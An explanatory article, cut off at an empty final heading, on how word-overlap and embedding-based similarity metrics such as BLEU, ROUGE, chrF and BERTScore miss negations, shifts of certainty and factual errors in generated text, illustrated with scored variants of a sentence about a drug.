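# Why text-similarity metrics miss changes of meaning, emphasis and fact in generated text

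## What does a text-similarity score compare, and what is it taken to show?

A text-similarity metric is a program that takes two texts and returns a number for how alike they are. Researchers mostly use these metrics to grade machine-written text, such as a translation, a summary or an answer to a question. The metric compares this text, called the *candidate*, with a *reference*, a text for the same task that is usually written by a person. Both are often based on a third text, the *source*, such as the foreign sentence being translated or the long article being summarized.

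WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs contests in which teams apply their systems to shared test data. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one of these contests with the Italian source "Non parliamo italiano" and the candidate translation "I don't speak Spanish!". A correct translation, "We don't speak Italian", could serve as the reference. The candidate gets both the speaker and the language wrong, and the illustration gives it a score of 25%.

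A reference-based metric compares the candidate with the English reference, while a reference-free metric compares it with the Italian source. The best-known scores are reference-based, and many of them don't use the source. So if the translator made a mistake in the reference, a candidate that gets that point right scores lower for it.

### Why developers want an automatic score

Bilingual readers can judge a translation better than any word count can, but they are sometimes too slow or too expensive to use. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wrote in *BLEU* (2002) that human evaluations took weeks or months of labour that nobody could reuse, while developers were changing their systems daily and needed to know which changes helped. They proposed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", as an automatic substitute for human judges. It assumes that a machine translation is better the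 closer it comes to a professional's, so it needs a numerical measure of closeness and a collection of good human translations. *ROUGE* (2004) applied the same thinking to summaries, with scores that count the words and word sequences a machine's summary shares with "ideal" summaries by people.

Today's similarity metrics fall into three families. *Word-overlap metrics* such as BLEU, ROUGE and chrF count the *n-grams*, or runs of n consecutive words or characters, that the candidate and reference share. *Embedding metrics* such as BERTScore use a language model to turn words or whole texts into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and measure how closely the candidate's embeddings point in the same direction as the reference's. *Trained metrics* such as BLEURT and COMET are models trained on human quality ratings to predict the rating a person would give. More recently, researchers have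 also used *LLM judges*, which are general-purpose language models prompted to rate a text or find its errors, often without a reference.

Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, explain the reasoning behind reference-based scoring. Developers assume that greater similarity to the reference means better output, and then expect the score to stand in for a human opinion. This treats any difference from the reference as a fault, but there is good evidence that it often isn't one. A team from Munich and Utrecht, in *References Matter* (2025), took three collections in which several people had summarised each document, and scored every human summary against the others. On one version of ROUGE, which runs from 0 to 100, the human summaries averaged 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 for the three collections. Competent people choose different words, so a low score on its own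 is weak evidence that a text is bad.

The same team had three raters score summaries of 48 documents without knowing who or what had written them. The machines' summaries mostly scored higher than the human references. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, for instance, averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence, against 4.54 for the human references. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, concludes that if developers expect a generated text to be better than a human one, it makes no sense to grade it by how closely it matches a human one. This objection is strongest when both texts are good. A reference can still be a useful standard for judging whether a candidate has changed the content, provided that the metric can separate a change of content from a change of wording.

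### Meaning, emphasis and truth

People draw at least three different conclusions from a high similarity score, and these are easy to confuse: that the candidate means what the reference means, that it keeps the reference's emphasis, and that it is true. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) surveys ways to check whether a text's content has survived transmission over a noisy channel. It groups BLEU, BERTScore and COMET under a single question, whether the received text preserved "the original meaning or wording". That combines two questions, one about meaning and one about wording, and neither is about whether the text is true.

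One sentence *entails* another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Here, two sentences have the same meaning when each entails the other.

*Emphasis* means which points a text makes central, and how strongly and certainly it states them. It can change while the facts stay the same. "The inspectors passed the bridge, though they found rust on one beam" and "The inspectors found rust on one beam, though they passed the bridge" report the same two events, but a mayor will probably do nothing after reading the first and may well order repairs after reading the second.

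A candidate can match its reference and still be false, because its truth depends on the facts, while a similarity metric compares it only with the reference. Suppose the reference is "Sydney is the capital of Australia". A candidate that copies it word for word gets full marks from any metric that counts shared words, even though it is false. The true candidate "Canberra is the capital of Australia" contradicts the reference and scores lower as a result. To infer truth from a high score, one has to establish that the candidate means what the reference means and that the reference is true. A similarity metric can help with the first of these at most.

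### Four sentences about a drug

Take as the reference the sentence "the drug may reduce deaths in older patients", and consider four candidates:

1. "this medicine could lower mortality among the elderly"
2. "the drug may not reduce deaths in older patients"
3. "the drug will reduce deaths in older patients"
4. "the drug may reduce deaths in younger patients"

Before any metric does, rank them yourself, by how well each could replace the reference in a leaflet for doctors.

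Most people will put sentence 1 at the top, with a wide gap below it. It changes nearly every word and keeps the claim.

Sentence 2 adds only the word "not", but in practice this reverses the claim, because a doctor who read it in a leaflet would take away the opposite advice. Strictly, the sentence is still compatible with the reference, since something that may happen also may not happen.

Sentence 3 replaces "may" with "will", which presents a possibility as a certainty. This is a change of emphasis, because emphasis includes how certain a claim is. The change is also a *factual distortion*, meaning that the candidate asserts something the reference or source does not support. The reference says "may reduce", which does not entail "will reduce".

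Sentence 4 keeps the right degree of certainty and moves the benefit to different people. The reference neither supports it nor rules it out.

The order of the last three is open to argument. A regulator might consider sentence 3 the worst, because patients could take the drug on the strength of its promise. A doctor with a sick 80-year-old might worry most about sentence 2, because it could discourage a useful treatment. But hardly anyone would dispute that sentence 1 is better than all three. By wording alone, sentence 1 comes last, because the only word it shares with the reference is "the", while each of the others differs from the reference by one word.

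Ranking the sentences also doesn't show which of them is true. If large trials had shown that the drug saves lives at every age, sentences 3 and 4 would be true but would still misreport the reference. If the trials had shown that the drug does nothing, the reference and its faithful paraphrase, sentence 1, would both be misleading.

### How researchers test a metric

Researchers usually test a metric against human ratings. For most language pairs at WMT25, the 2025 contest, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it on a slider from 0% to 100%, where 0% meant "broken", 33% "flawed", 66% "good" and 100% "perfect". For two of the sixteen pairs, the score was instead calculated from the errors, generally by taking off one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

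The organisers then compared each metric's scores with the human ones at two levels. At the *segment level*, they checked whether the metric gave the higher score to the translation of a passage that people preferred. At the *system level*, they averaged scores over a whole test set and checked whether the metric ranked the competing systems as people did. BLEU's inventors claimed agreement only at the system level. They expected its scores on single sentences to differ often from human judgments, but thought these differences would average out because every system is scored against the same references. In their own trial of three commercial translation programs and two human translators, the n-gram counts ranked the five in the same order as ten native English speakers did.

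More recent results cover all three families. Tencent's Hunyuan team, in *Hy-MT3* (2026), reproduces figures from the 2026 contest, averaged over eight translation directions:

| Scorer | Type | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | word-overlap (on characters) | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| BERTScore | embedding | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMET22 | trained | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |

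The two columns use different measures of agreement, so scores can be compared only within a column. The LLM judge leads in both. Among the similarity metrics, chrF, which matches short strings of characters, beats BERTScore at both levels and COMET22 at the system level. This may not be a fluke of one year, since Lavie and colleagues reported that in 2025 chrF, BERTScore and another embedding metric, YiSi-1, took the top places at the segment level, ahead of trained metrics that had recently been strong. They called the result surprising and did not fully explain it. The LLM judges trailed on single segments in 2025 but had moved ahead by 2026.

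Human ratings are also a rough standard. The Hunyuan team asked ten professional annotators to score the same 651 translations out of 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points, about half the distance between "flawed" and "good" on the WMT25 slider. Some of any metric's disagreement with human ratings therefore comes from annotators disagreeing with each other.

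Agreement tests mostly use ordinary text, in which any one kind of error may be rare. A *contrast pair* tests one kind of error directly. Researchers write a correct and an incorrect candidate for the same reference, and the metric passes if the correct one scores higher. They need to decide only which candidate is wrong, not how many points a metric should deduct for a wrong "not". Pairing sentence 1 of the drug sentences with each of the others gives three contrast pairs.

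A *challenge set* is a collection of such pairs designed to test for specific kinds of error. WMT invites outside research teams to build challenge sets and analyse the results. The 2025 sets showed that some evaluation systems were still vulnerable to fluent text with an irrelevant meaning, and that others had a systematic gender bias.

### Where the scores are still in use

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published at four leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. Among translation papers, 87.4% used BLEU, by then more than twenty years old, while ROUGE and BERTScore dominated summarisation papers. The share of papers using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but researchers have mostly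 added newer scores to the old ones instead of replacing them.

Contest organisers rely on word overlap too. *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026), a shared task on translating Arabic dialects, uses a BLEU variant and chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts short word sequences, for its first two subtasks. This can be a sound choice. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from the main WMT25 translation contest, used chrF++ for translation from English into Bhojpuri and Maasai because the more sophisticated scorers agreed poorly with one another on those languages.

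Papers usually do not state what a metric is supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues had two annotators check 183 mentions of metrics in 50 randomly chosen papers. Only 21% to 36% of the mentions named the quality the metric was meant to assess.

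## How do word-overlap metrics score a text, and where is meaning lost?

A word-overlap metric counts the n-grams that the candidate and the reference share, then divides that count by one of two totals. *Precision* divides by the number of n-grams in the candidate, so it measures how much of the candidate also appears in the reference. *Recall* divides by the number in the reference, so it measures how much of the reference the candidate covers. A one-word candidate can have perfect precision, and a candidate containing the whole dictionary would have nearly perfect recall, so each metric needs some guard against candidates that score well only because they are very short or very long.

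### BLEU

BLEU calculates precision separately for runs of one, two, three and four words. Without a limit on matches, the candidate "the the the the the the the" would have a single-word precision of 7 out of 7 against the reference "the cat is on the mat", because every word in it occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore *clips* the count, so that a word can match no more times than it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the precision falls to 2 out of 7.

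A *brevity penalty* (BP) guards against very short candidates. If c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. A candidate half as long as its reference keeps about 37% of its score. The full formula is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the clipped precision for single words, p₂ for pairs, and so on. For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the matches and the n-grams across all sentences before dividing. The inventors' idea was that single-word matches would show whether a translation kept the information, and longer matches whether it read like good English.

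BLEU uses the geometric mean of four scores, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. Tavakolian and colleagues compare "It is freezing today" with the reference "The weather is cold today". Two of the four words match, but no pair of neighbouring words does, so BLEU is zero for a close paraphrase. Many programs avoid this by adding a small amount to empty counts, which is called *smoothing*.

### ROUGE

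ROUGE came out of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), where, Chin-Yew Lin wrote in *ROUGE*, even simple human grading of the summaries would have taken over 3,000 hours. BLEU measures precision, but Lin's main score measures recall:

ROUGE-N = n-grams in the reference that the candidate matches ÷ all n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of this series by the length of the reference to get recall, and by the length of the candidate to get precision.

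Lin designed ROUGE-L partly to fix a weakness of ROUGE-2. The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference "police killed the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score even though the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5. But it also gives 0.5 to "the gunman police killed", in which the police are still the killers.

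Researchers now usually report ROUGE as an *F1 score*, which balances precision P and recall R: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Examples include *PRvL* (2025), which tests how well language models remove personal details from text, and *WILSON* (2026), which is about generating diagnostic text from pathology images.

### METEOR and chrF

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed *METEOR* to fix several faults in BLEU. BLEU accounts for recall only through its brevity penalty, and its geometric mean can make scores for single sentences meaningless. It also uses long n-grams as an indirect test of grammar and does not identify which candidate word corresponds to which reference word.

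METEOR first matches identical words in the two texts, then words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It then groups the matched words into *chunks*, runs of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. More chunks mean that the word order differs more.

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matched words)³

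METEOR = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

METEOR's Fmean gives recall nine times the weight of precision. On Chinese-to-English systems from 2003, METEOR's system-level scores correlated with human ratings at 0.964, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. Recall alone reached 0.941, so most of the gain came from measuring how much of the reference the candidate covered. The correlation was much weaker on single sentences, at 0.331 for the Chinese data and 0.347 for the Arabic. Matching synonyms added little to these figures, which were 0.318 and 0.329 without it.

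Maja Popović proposed chrF in 2015 as a simple score built only from runs of characters, which until then had mostly served as ingredients in more complicated metrics. It calculates precision and recall for runs of one to six characters and averages each over the six lengths, giving chrP and chrR. Then

chrF = (1 + β²) × chrP × chrR / (β² × chrP + chrR)

where β is usually 2, which favours recall. Because it works on characters, chrF doesn't need a program to split the text into words, and it gives partial credit when "reduced" stands in for "reduces". This is helpful in languages whose words change their endings a lot.

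### Scoring the drug sentences

The reference was "the drug may reduce deaths in older patients". Here is the BLEU calculation for the candidate with "not" in it:

- Eight of its nine words match, so p₁ = 8/9.
- It has eight pairs, and the insertion spoils "may not" and "not reduce", so p₂ = 6/8.
- Four of its seven three-word runs match, so p₃ = 4/7.
- Two of its six four-word runs match, so p₄ = 2/6.

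The product is 0.127, and its fourth root is 0.597. The candidate is longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty. The table shows this candidate's other scores and the scores of the three other candidates. The ROUGE scores are F1 scores, and the METEOR scores leave out synonyms for now.

| Candidate | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| this medicine could lower mortality among the elderly | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.191 |
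| the drug may not reduce deaths in older patients | 0.597 | 0.941 | 0.800 | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| the drug will reduce deaths in older patients | 0.595 | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.865 | 0.833 |
| the drug may reduce deaths in younger patients | 0.707 | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.865 | 0.833 |

ROUGE-L gives the same scores as ROUGE-1 here, because the shared words are in the same order in each pair of texts.

Every metric gives the faithful paraphrase the lowest score, by a wide margin, and all except BLEU give the negation the highest. Under Lin's original recall-only definition of ROUGE-1, the negation scores 1, the same as an exact copy, because it contains every word of the reference. METEOR weights recall heavily, so the negation scores almost as high there.

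BLEU's order is odd in a different way. The sentence about younger patients scores 0.707 and the one that replaces "may" with "will" scores 0.595, though each changes a single word. "Younger" is the second-last word, so it breaks fewer of the longer runs of matching words than "will", which is nearer the middle.

*LexFlip* (2026) shows the same problem in sentences of French law. It makes small edits that reverse or distort their meaning, such as deleting "ne pas" (not), swapping "must" with "may", swapping "before" with "after", or multiplying an amount by ten. One of the scores it includes is token Jaccard, the number of different words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together. The edits lowered this score by only 7.9% of the gap between the score for an identical sentence and the score for an unrelated one.

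### Why a serious error costs so little

Each word counts the same, however much it affects the meaning. Dropping "the" from the start of the reference gives a ROUGE-1 score of 0.933, which is lower than the 0.941 for inserting "not". One wrong word also lowers the score less in a longer text. Replacing one word in an eight-word sentence lowers ROUGE-1 to 0.875, but replacing one in a 100-word summary lowers it only to 0.99.

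Metrics also capture word order only in part. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) calculated how many ways a sentence can be reordered without lowering its BLEU score. Their example was a garbled machine translation that began "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". They marked every place where two neighbouring words did not match a pair in any of four references. Cutting the sentence at these places and shuffling the pieces destroys no matches, so BLEU cannot fall. If the sentence has k words and b matching pairs, there are at least (k − b)! such orderings. Counting punctuation marks as words, the example has 18 words and 10 matching pairs, which gives 8!, or 40,320. One of these orderings begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". Some sentences from the system that came second under BLEU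 in a 2005 evaluation had more than 10⁷³ orderings.

This argument has weakened with time. Callison-Burch and colleagues themselves pointed out that the number of orderings falls as a translation gets closer to its reference. The negated drug sentence has nine words and six matching word pairs, so it has only 3! = 6 orderings, and a modern system would hardly ever produce the five garbled ones. Their point about substitution has held up better. Since "when" and "taken" appeared in none of the references, BLEU would give the same score if they were replaced with "black" and "helicopters".

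Matching longer runs of words does not clearly help. Oliva and colleagues collect contradictory results for ROUGE. In 2013, Rankel and colleagues found that ROUGE-1 agreed least with human judgments of news summaries and ROUGE-4 agreed most. In 2017, Peyrard and colleagues found that ROUGE-1 was best on a different kind of data.

Finally, of these metrics, only METEOR gives credit for a different word with the same meaning. Callison-Burch and colleagues compare two translations of a sentence about Kharazi, an Iranian minister who was boycotting a conference. One translation never made clear that he was staying away, and two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it kept. The other included everything but used "will not attend" for "would boycott" and "interfering" for "meddling", and the judges gave it 5 and 4. The two had similar numbers of matching n-grams, and the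 worse one matched more single words, 27 to 24.

METEOR's synonym matching only partly solves this. Suppose a perfect thesaurus paired "medicine" with "drug", "could" with "may", "lower" with "reduce", "mortality" with "deaths", "among" with "in" and "elderly" with "older". The paraphrase of the drug sentence would then match on seven of its eight words, but METEOR would still score it only 0.841, below all three distorted candidates. It loses points because it replaces "older patients" with "the elderly", which has a different grammatical structure.

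Synonym matching can also hide a change of meaning. METEOR counts two words as synonyms if they share any sense, even one that isn't in use in the text. Words that are synonyms in everyday language can also differ in a technical text. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) note in *JUDGEBERT* that in Quebec law "automobile" covers only vehicles that run on mechanical force, while "vehicle" also covers those that run on human force, such as bicycles. Swapping one word for the other in an insurance contract changes what the contract covers.

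### When leaving a text alone beats improving it

Text simplification is a useful test of word-overlap metrics because the task is to change the wording and keep the meaning. *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (Sulem, Abend and Rappoport, 2018) examines one common way to simplify text, splitting a long sentence into shorter ones. Four annotators split 359 sentences by hand. The study then used BLEU to score these human versions, as if they were system output, against existing references that contained no splits.

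On a scale of 0 to 100, the unchanged original sentences scored 59.85 with one reference, and the human versions averaged 43.90. With eight references, the scores were 94.63 and 73.03. Three native English speakers rated the same texts and found a much smaller difference in meaning. On a scale of 1 to 5 for keeping the meaning, they gave the human versions 4.70 and the unchanged text 5.00.

The researchers also ranked whole systems by BLEU and by human ratings of meaning preservation. Among seven systems that did no splitting, the two rankings had a correlation of 1.00 with one reference and 0.89 with eight. When the researchers added the human split versions, the correlations fell to 0.08 and 0.13. A cruder measure, the number of character edits between the output and the original sentence, did better in this second test, with a correlation of 0.51.

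The samples were small, with seven systems in the first test and twelve entries in the second, five of which were the four human versions and their average. But the researchers tested a plausible explanation for the pattern. BLEU also correlated with how little a system had changed its input, at 0.86 and 0.82 among the systems without splitting. When systems differ mainly in how badly they damage a sentence, the one that changes least also keeps the most meaning, so BLEU appears to measure meaning well. This no longer holds when some entries change a lot and do it well.

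The references contained no splits, which might have made the comparison unfair, so Sulem and colleagues also used human split versions as references for six systems that mainly split sentences. BLEU's correlation with meaning preservation was still only 0.11, and its correlation with simplicity was −0.70, so the systems that people found simpler tended to score lower. Seven years later, Beauchemin and colleagues repeated the warning about meaning, though they noted that researchers still commonly use BLEU to judge fluency in simplification.

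### The case for word overlap

The drug sentences are in one way an unfair test, since BLEU's designers meant it for averages over a large test set, preferably with several references. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) observed that researchers very often used it on single sentences with a single reference, and that campaigns such as WMT supplied only one reference. Some of the criticism therefore applies to how researchers use BLEU.

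Averaging reduces errors that go in either direction by chance, but not errors that always go in the same direction, and overlap metrics always penalize a wrong "not" too little and a good synonym too much. Suppose a test set has 100 sentences built like the drug sentence. System A copies every reference exactly, except that it inserts a false "not" into five of them. System B gets every sentence right but writes "medicine" for "drug" in twenty of them. BLEU over the whole test set is 0.979 for system A and 0.943 for system B. Adding another thousand sentences with the same mix would not change this.

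The 2005 evaluation that Callison-Burch and colleagues studied shows the same problem with real systems. The entry that human judges ranked first out of seven came sixth under BLEU. English speakers had helped to produce it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result, while the other entries all came from statistical systems with the same training data. BLEU explained 14% of the variation in the human scores for meaning when the researchers included this entry, and 87% when they left it out. They concluded that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They still recommended BLEU for following small changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing very different designs or detecting improvements that are rare in the test set. A fix that stops a system from occasionally dropping a "not" is one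 such improvement.

Adding references helps with paraphrases but not with negation. If the paraphrase of the drug sentence were a second reference, it would score 1 instead of 0, but this works only for wordings that somebody has already written down. The negated sentence would score at least as high as before, because an extra reference can only add matches. The measured benefit is also smaller than the designers hoped. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) tested 22 translation systems and found that BLEU agreed with human judgments no better with several references than with one. The best agreement came from a single, deliberately paraphrased reference, although paraphrased references made BLEU scores much lower.

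The strongest argument for overlap metrics is practical. They are fast, need little computation, and give the same pair of texts the same score every time, provided that everyone splits the text into words in the same way. The SacreBLEU program exists to standardise this. In the 2025 WMT contest, chrF also did well against metrics that need far more computation. But a reproducible score can still be wrong about meaning, so whether it is suitable depends on its purpose. *WILSON* reports BLEU but warns that, on long diagnostic texts with one reference, it reflects "lexical mimicry rather than diagnostic correctness". *PRvL* uses BLEU and ROUGE only to check that a redacted text is still fluent and well structured, and measures the redaction itself in other ways.

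*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports experiments that alter the internal workings of language models to make them add or drop a negation while translating. On one of its two test sets, the paper uses chrF to check that the rest of the sentence is preserved, by comparing the altered translation with the model's ordinary translation of the opposite sentence. It uses separate rules, written for each language, to check whether the negation is there.

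## Why do embedding metrics score contradictory sentences as similar?

Researchers developed embedding metrics partly because word-overlap metrics penalize good paraphrases. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the wrong sentence shares more words with the reference. An embedding metric can give credit for "imported" because its embedding is close to that of "foreign". But the embeddings of "hot" and "cold" are also close, so a metric that gives nearly full credit for a synonym tends to do the same for an opposite.

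### How embedding metrics calculate a score

A language model splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding. In models such as BERT, the embeddings are *contextual*, meaning that a token's embedding depends on the words around it. For example, "bank" gets one embedding in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans.

A sentence-embedding model then combines the token embeddings into a single embedding for the whole sentence, often by averaging them. To compare two sentences, the metric takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings x and y:

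cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |x| is the length of x. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Nothing in the cosine formula makes a sentence and its negation score near −1. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that what a model places close together depends entirely on what its developers trained it to do. A model trained to place paraphrases close together may still place a question far from its correct answer.

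BERTScore skips the averaging into one sentence embedding and compares tokens instead:

1. It computes a contextual embedding for every token in the reference and the candidate.
2. For each reference token, it finds the candidate token with the highest cosine. The average of these best matches is the recall.
3. For each candidate token, it finds the best match in the reference in the same way. This average is the precision.
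4. It combines the two into an F1 score, which Zhang and colleagues recommend as the most reliable of the three figures.

The first of two optional adjustments, *inverse document frequency* (IDF), gives rare tokens more weight. A token's weight is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it. Ignoring a small smoothing term, a token found in half the sentences weighs 0.69 and a token found in one sentence per thousand weighs 6.9.

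The second adjustment, *rescaling*, makes the scores easier to read. Zhang and colleagues noticed that BERTScore uses only a small part of the range from −1 to 1. To find the bottom of this range, they averaged the scores of a million pairs of random web sentences for each language and model, which gave a baseline b. The rescaled score is (score − b) / (1 − b). The same rule applies to every score, so rescaling cannot change which of two candidates ranks higher.

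BERTScore clearly outperformed BLEU in its developers' tests. On data from the 2018 WMT contest, its segment-level correlation with human judgments was 0.550 for German-to-English translation, compared with 0.415 for BLEU, and 0.264 for Chinese-to-English, compared with 0.178.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The reference is again "the drug may reduce deaths in older patients", with each word treated as one token. The cosines are invented to show the arithmetic. A word matched with itself gets 0.95 because its context has changed a little, a wrong word gets 0.80 with its nearest match, and every word in the paraphrase gets 0.85.

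| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the drug may not reduce deaths in older patients | 0.933 | 0.950 | 0.942 |
| the drug will reduce deaths in older patients | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| this medicine could lower mortality among the elderly | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |

The correct paraphrase scores lowest. The candidate with "will" has seven tokens at 0.95 and one at 0.80, which average 0.931. The candidate with "not" scores even higher, because all eight reference tokens still have a match and the extra word affects only precision.

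For the paraphrase to score higher, the cosine between "may" and "will" would have to be below 0.15 with eight tokens, and below −1.05, which is impossible, with twenty. So if these figures are roughly right, representing the one wrong word better could not fix the ranking of a sentence of ordinary length, unless that word also changed the embeddings of the words around it.

IDF weighting doesn't solve this either. In the eight-token sentence, the wrong word would need more than fourteen times the weight of each other word before the paraphrase scored higher. But IDF generally gives common words like "may", "will" and "not" less weight than "drug" or "deaths". Rescaling with a baseline of 0.80 would spread the scores out to 0.71, 0.66 and 0.25 but keep their order.

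### How real metrics score contradictions

*MATCHA* (Li, Etoglu and colleagues, 2026) compares two candidate sentences with the reference "Growth is not affected by caffeine consumption". The correct candidate is "Drinking coffee does not affect your growth", and the incorrect one is "Drinking coffee will stunt your growth". Three annotators gave the correct sentence the best grade and the incorrect one the worst. BERTScore gave the correct sentence 82.00 and the incorrect one 77.20 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings gave them 81.00 and 77.19.

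The same team then averaged the scores of several metrics over two larger collections. TruthfulQA pairs questions that invite common misconceptions with correct and incorrect answers. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs labelled by their logical relation. Here a candidate counts as "correct" if the other sentence entails it and "incorrect" if the other sentence contradicts it.

| Metric | TruthfulQA, correct | TruthfulQA, incorrect | MultiNLI, correct | MultiNLI, incorrect |
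|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.72 | 35.78 | 38.07 | 30.38 |
| BERTScore | 83.80 | 81.29 | 84.06 | 80.62 |
| Sentence-embedding cosine | 70.77 | 63.11 | 71.59 | 56.79 |
| SimCSE | 68.98 | 55.77 | 76.29 | 49.55 |
| BLEURT | −29.73 | −63.46 | −39.16 | −75.55 |

SimCSE is another sentence-embedding model. BLEURT's scores can be negative. All five metrics score the correct statements higher on average, but BERTScore does so by only 2.51 points on TruthfulQA and 3.44 on MultiNLI.

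These gaps make BERTScore look somewhat weaker than it is, because its scores fall in a narrow range. In a third collection, of image captions, correct captions averaged 83.01 and captions for a different image averaged 73.30. Since even an irrelevant caption scored only about ten points lower, a drop of three or four points for a contradiction is more significant than it looks. Li and colleagues also classify the candidates as correct or incorrect using a cut-off at the middle of the scale, which puts every BERTScore result on the same side. A cut-off suited to BERTScore's actual range would have been a fairer test.

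A more serious failure is ranking a contradiction above a paraphrase. Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, tested 18 measures on computer code and on text. For the text, they took short descriptions of programming tasks from Stack Overflow and used a program to replace words with synonyms or antonyms, or to insert or remove a negation. They kept 1,563 descriptions on which every edit worked. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

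| Measure | Synonyms | Negation | Antonyms | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (sentence embedding) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| text-embedding-3-large (sentence embedding) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

BERTScore rated both antonyms and negations above synonyms. The two sentence-embedding models rated antonyms a little below synonyms, but OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored negations almost the same as synonyms, and all-mpnet-base-v2 scored negations higher than synonyms. Only the LLM judge clearly separated antonyms and negations from synonyms.

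The BLEU row shows that the synonym edits changed many more words than the negations did, so the comparison mixes the effect of changing the meaning with the effect of rewording. The sentence-embedding models scored synonyms only slightly higher than antonyms, but this is more impressive given that the antonym versions kept more of the original words.

### Opposites occur in similar contexts

Language models learn embeddings by predicting words from the words around them, so words that appear in the same surroundings end up with similar embeddings. Opposites share most of their surroundings. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Either adjective fits after "the water is". A model has to learn that temperature words fit there, but it can do much of its prediction task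 without placing "hot" and "cold" far apart.

A contextual model could in principle use the rest of the sentence to tell opposites from synonyms. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) measured the cosine similarity of synonym pairs and antonym pairs at different layers of language models. In a model called Pythia, the two differed modestly at the first layer, and the difference disappeared in later layers. Yet a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, could recover the distinction. The paper concludes that the model represents the relation between two words, but in specific activations that have little effect on overall similarity.

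This explanation fits antonyms better than negation, because "not" isn't the opposite of any word in the drug sentence. The negated sentence scores highly mostly because its other words are unchanged.

### One decisive word among many

As with word overlap, one wrong word lowers the score less in a longer text. Replacing "may" with "will" lowered the score by 0.019 in the worked example but would lower it by only 0.0015 in a text of 100 tokens.

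*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a 44-word sentence from a notice about Fulbright scholars, which begins "However, additional funding may be available". Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine of 0.96 between the two versions. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. This is a single example with one embedding model, SONAR, but it shows that reversing a sentence's meaning can have little effect on the cosine when the other words stay the same.

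*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) tested this more systematically by comparing negations with harmless insertions. Some embedding models separated the two and others did not. The paper suggests that cosine similarity may be part of the problem, because it reduces the comparison to one number and the change may be too local to affect that number much.

An experiment on models that match images with text supports this idea. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) compared the embeddings of phrases such as "X" and "not X". Adding "not" shifted the embedding by 31% of its length, and the shifts for different objects pointed in broadly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.62 to one another. Ranking images by this direction alone gave the correct order for the negated phrase about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The embedding therefore contains a signal for negation, but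 if both embeddings have a length of 1, a shift of 0.31 still leaves their cosine at about 0.95.

### Who did what to whom

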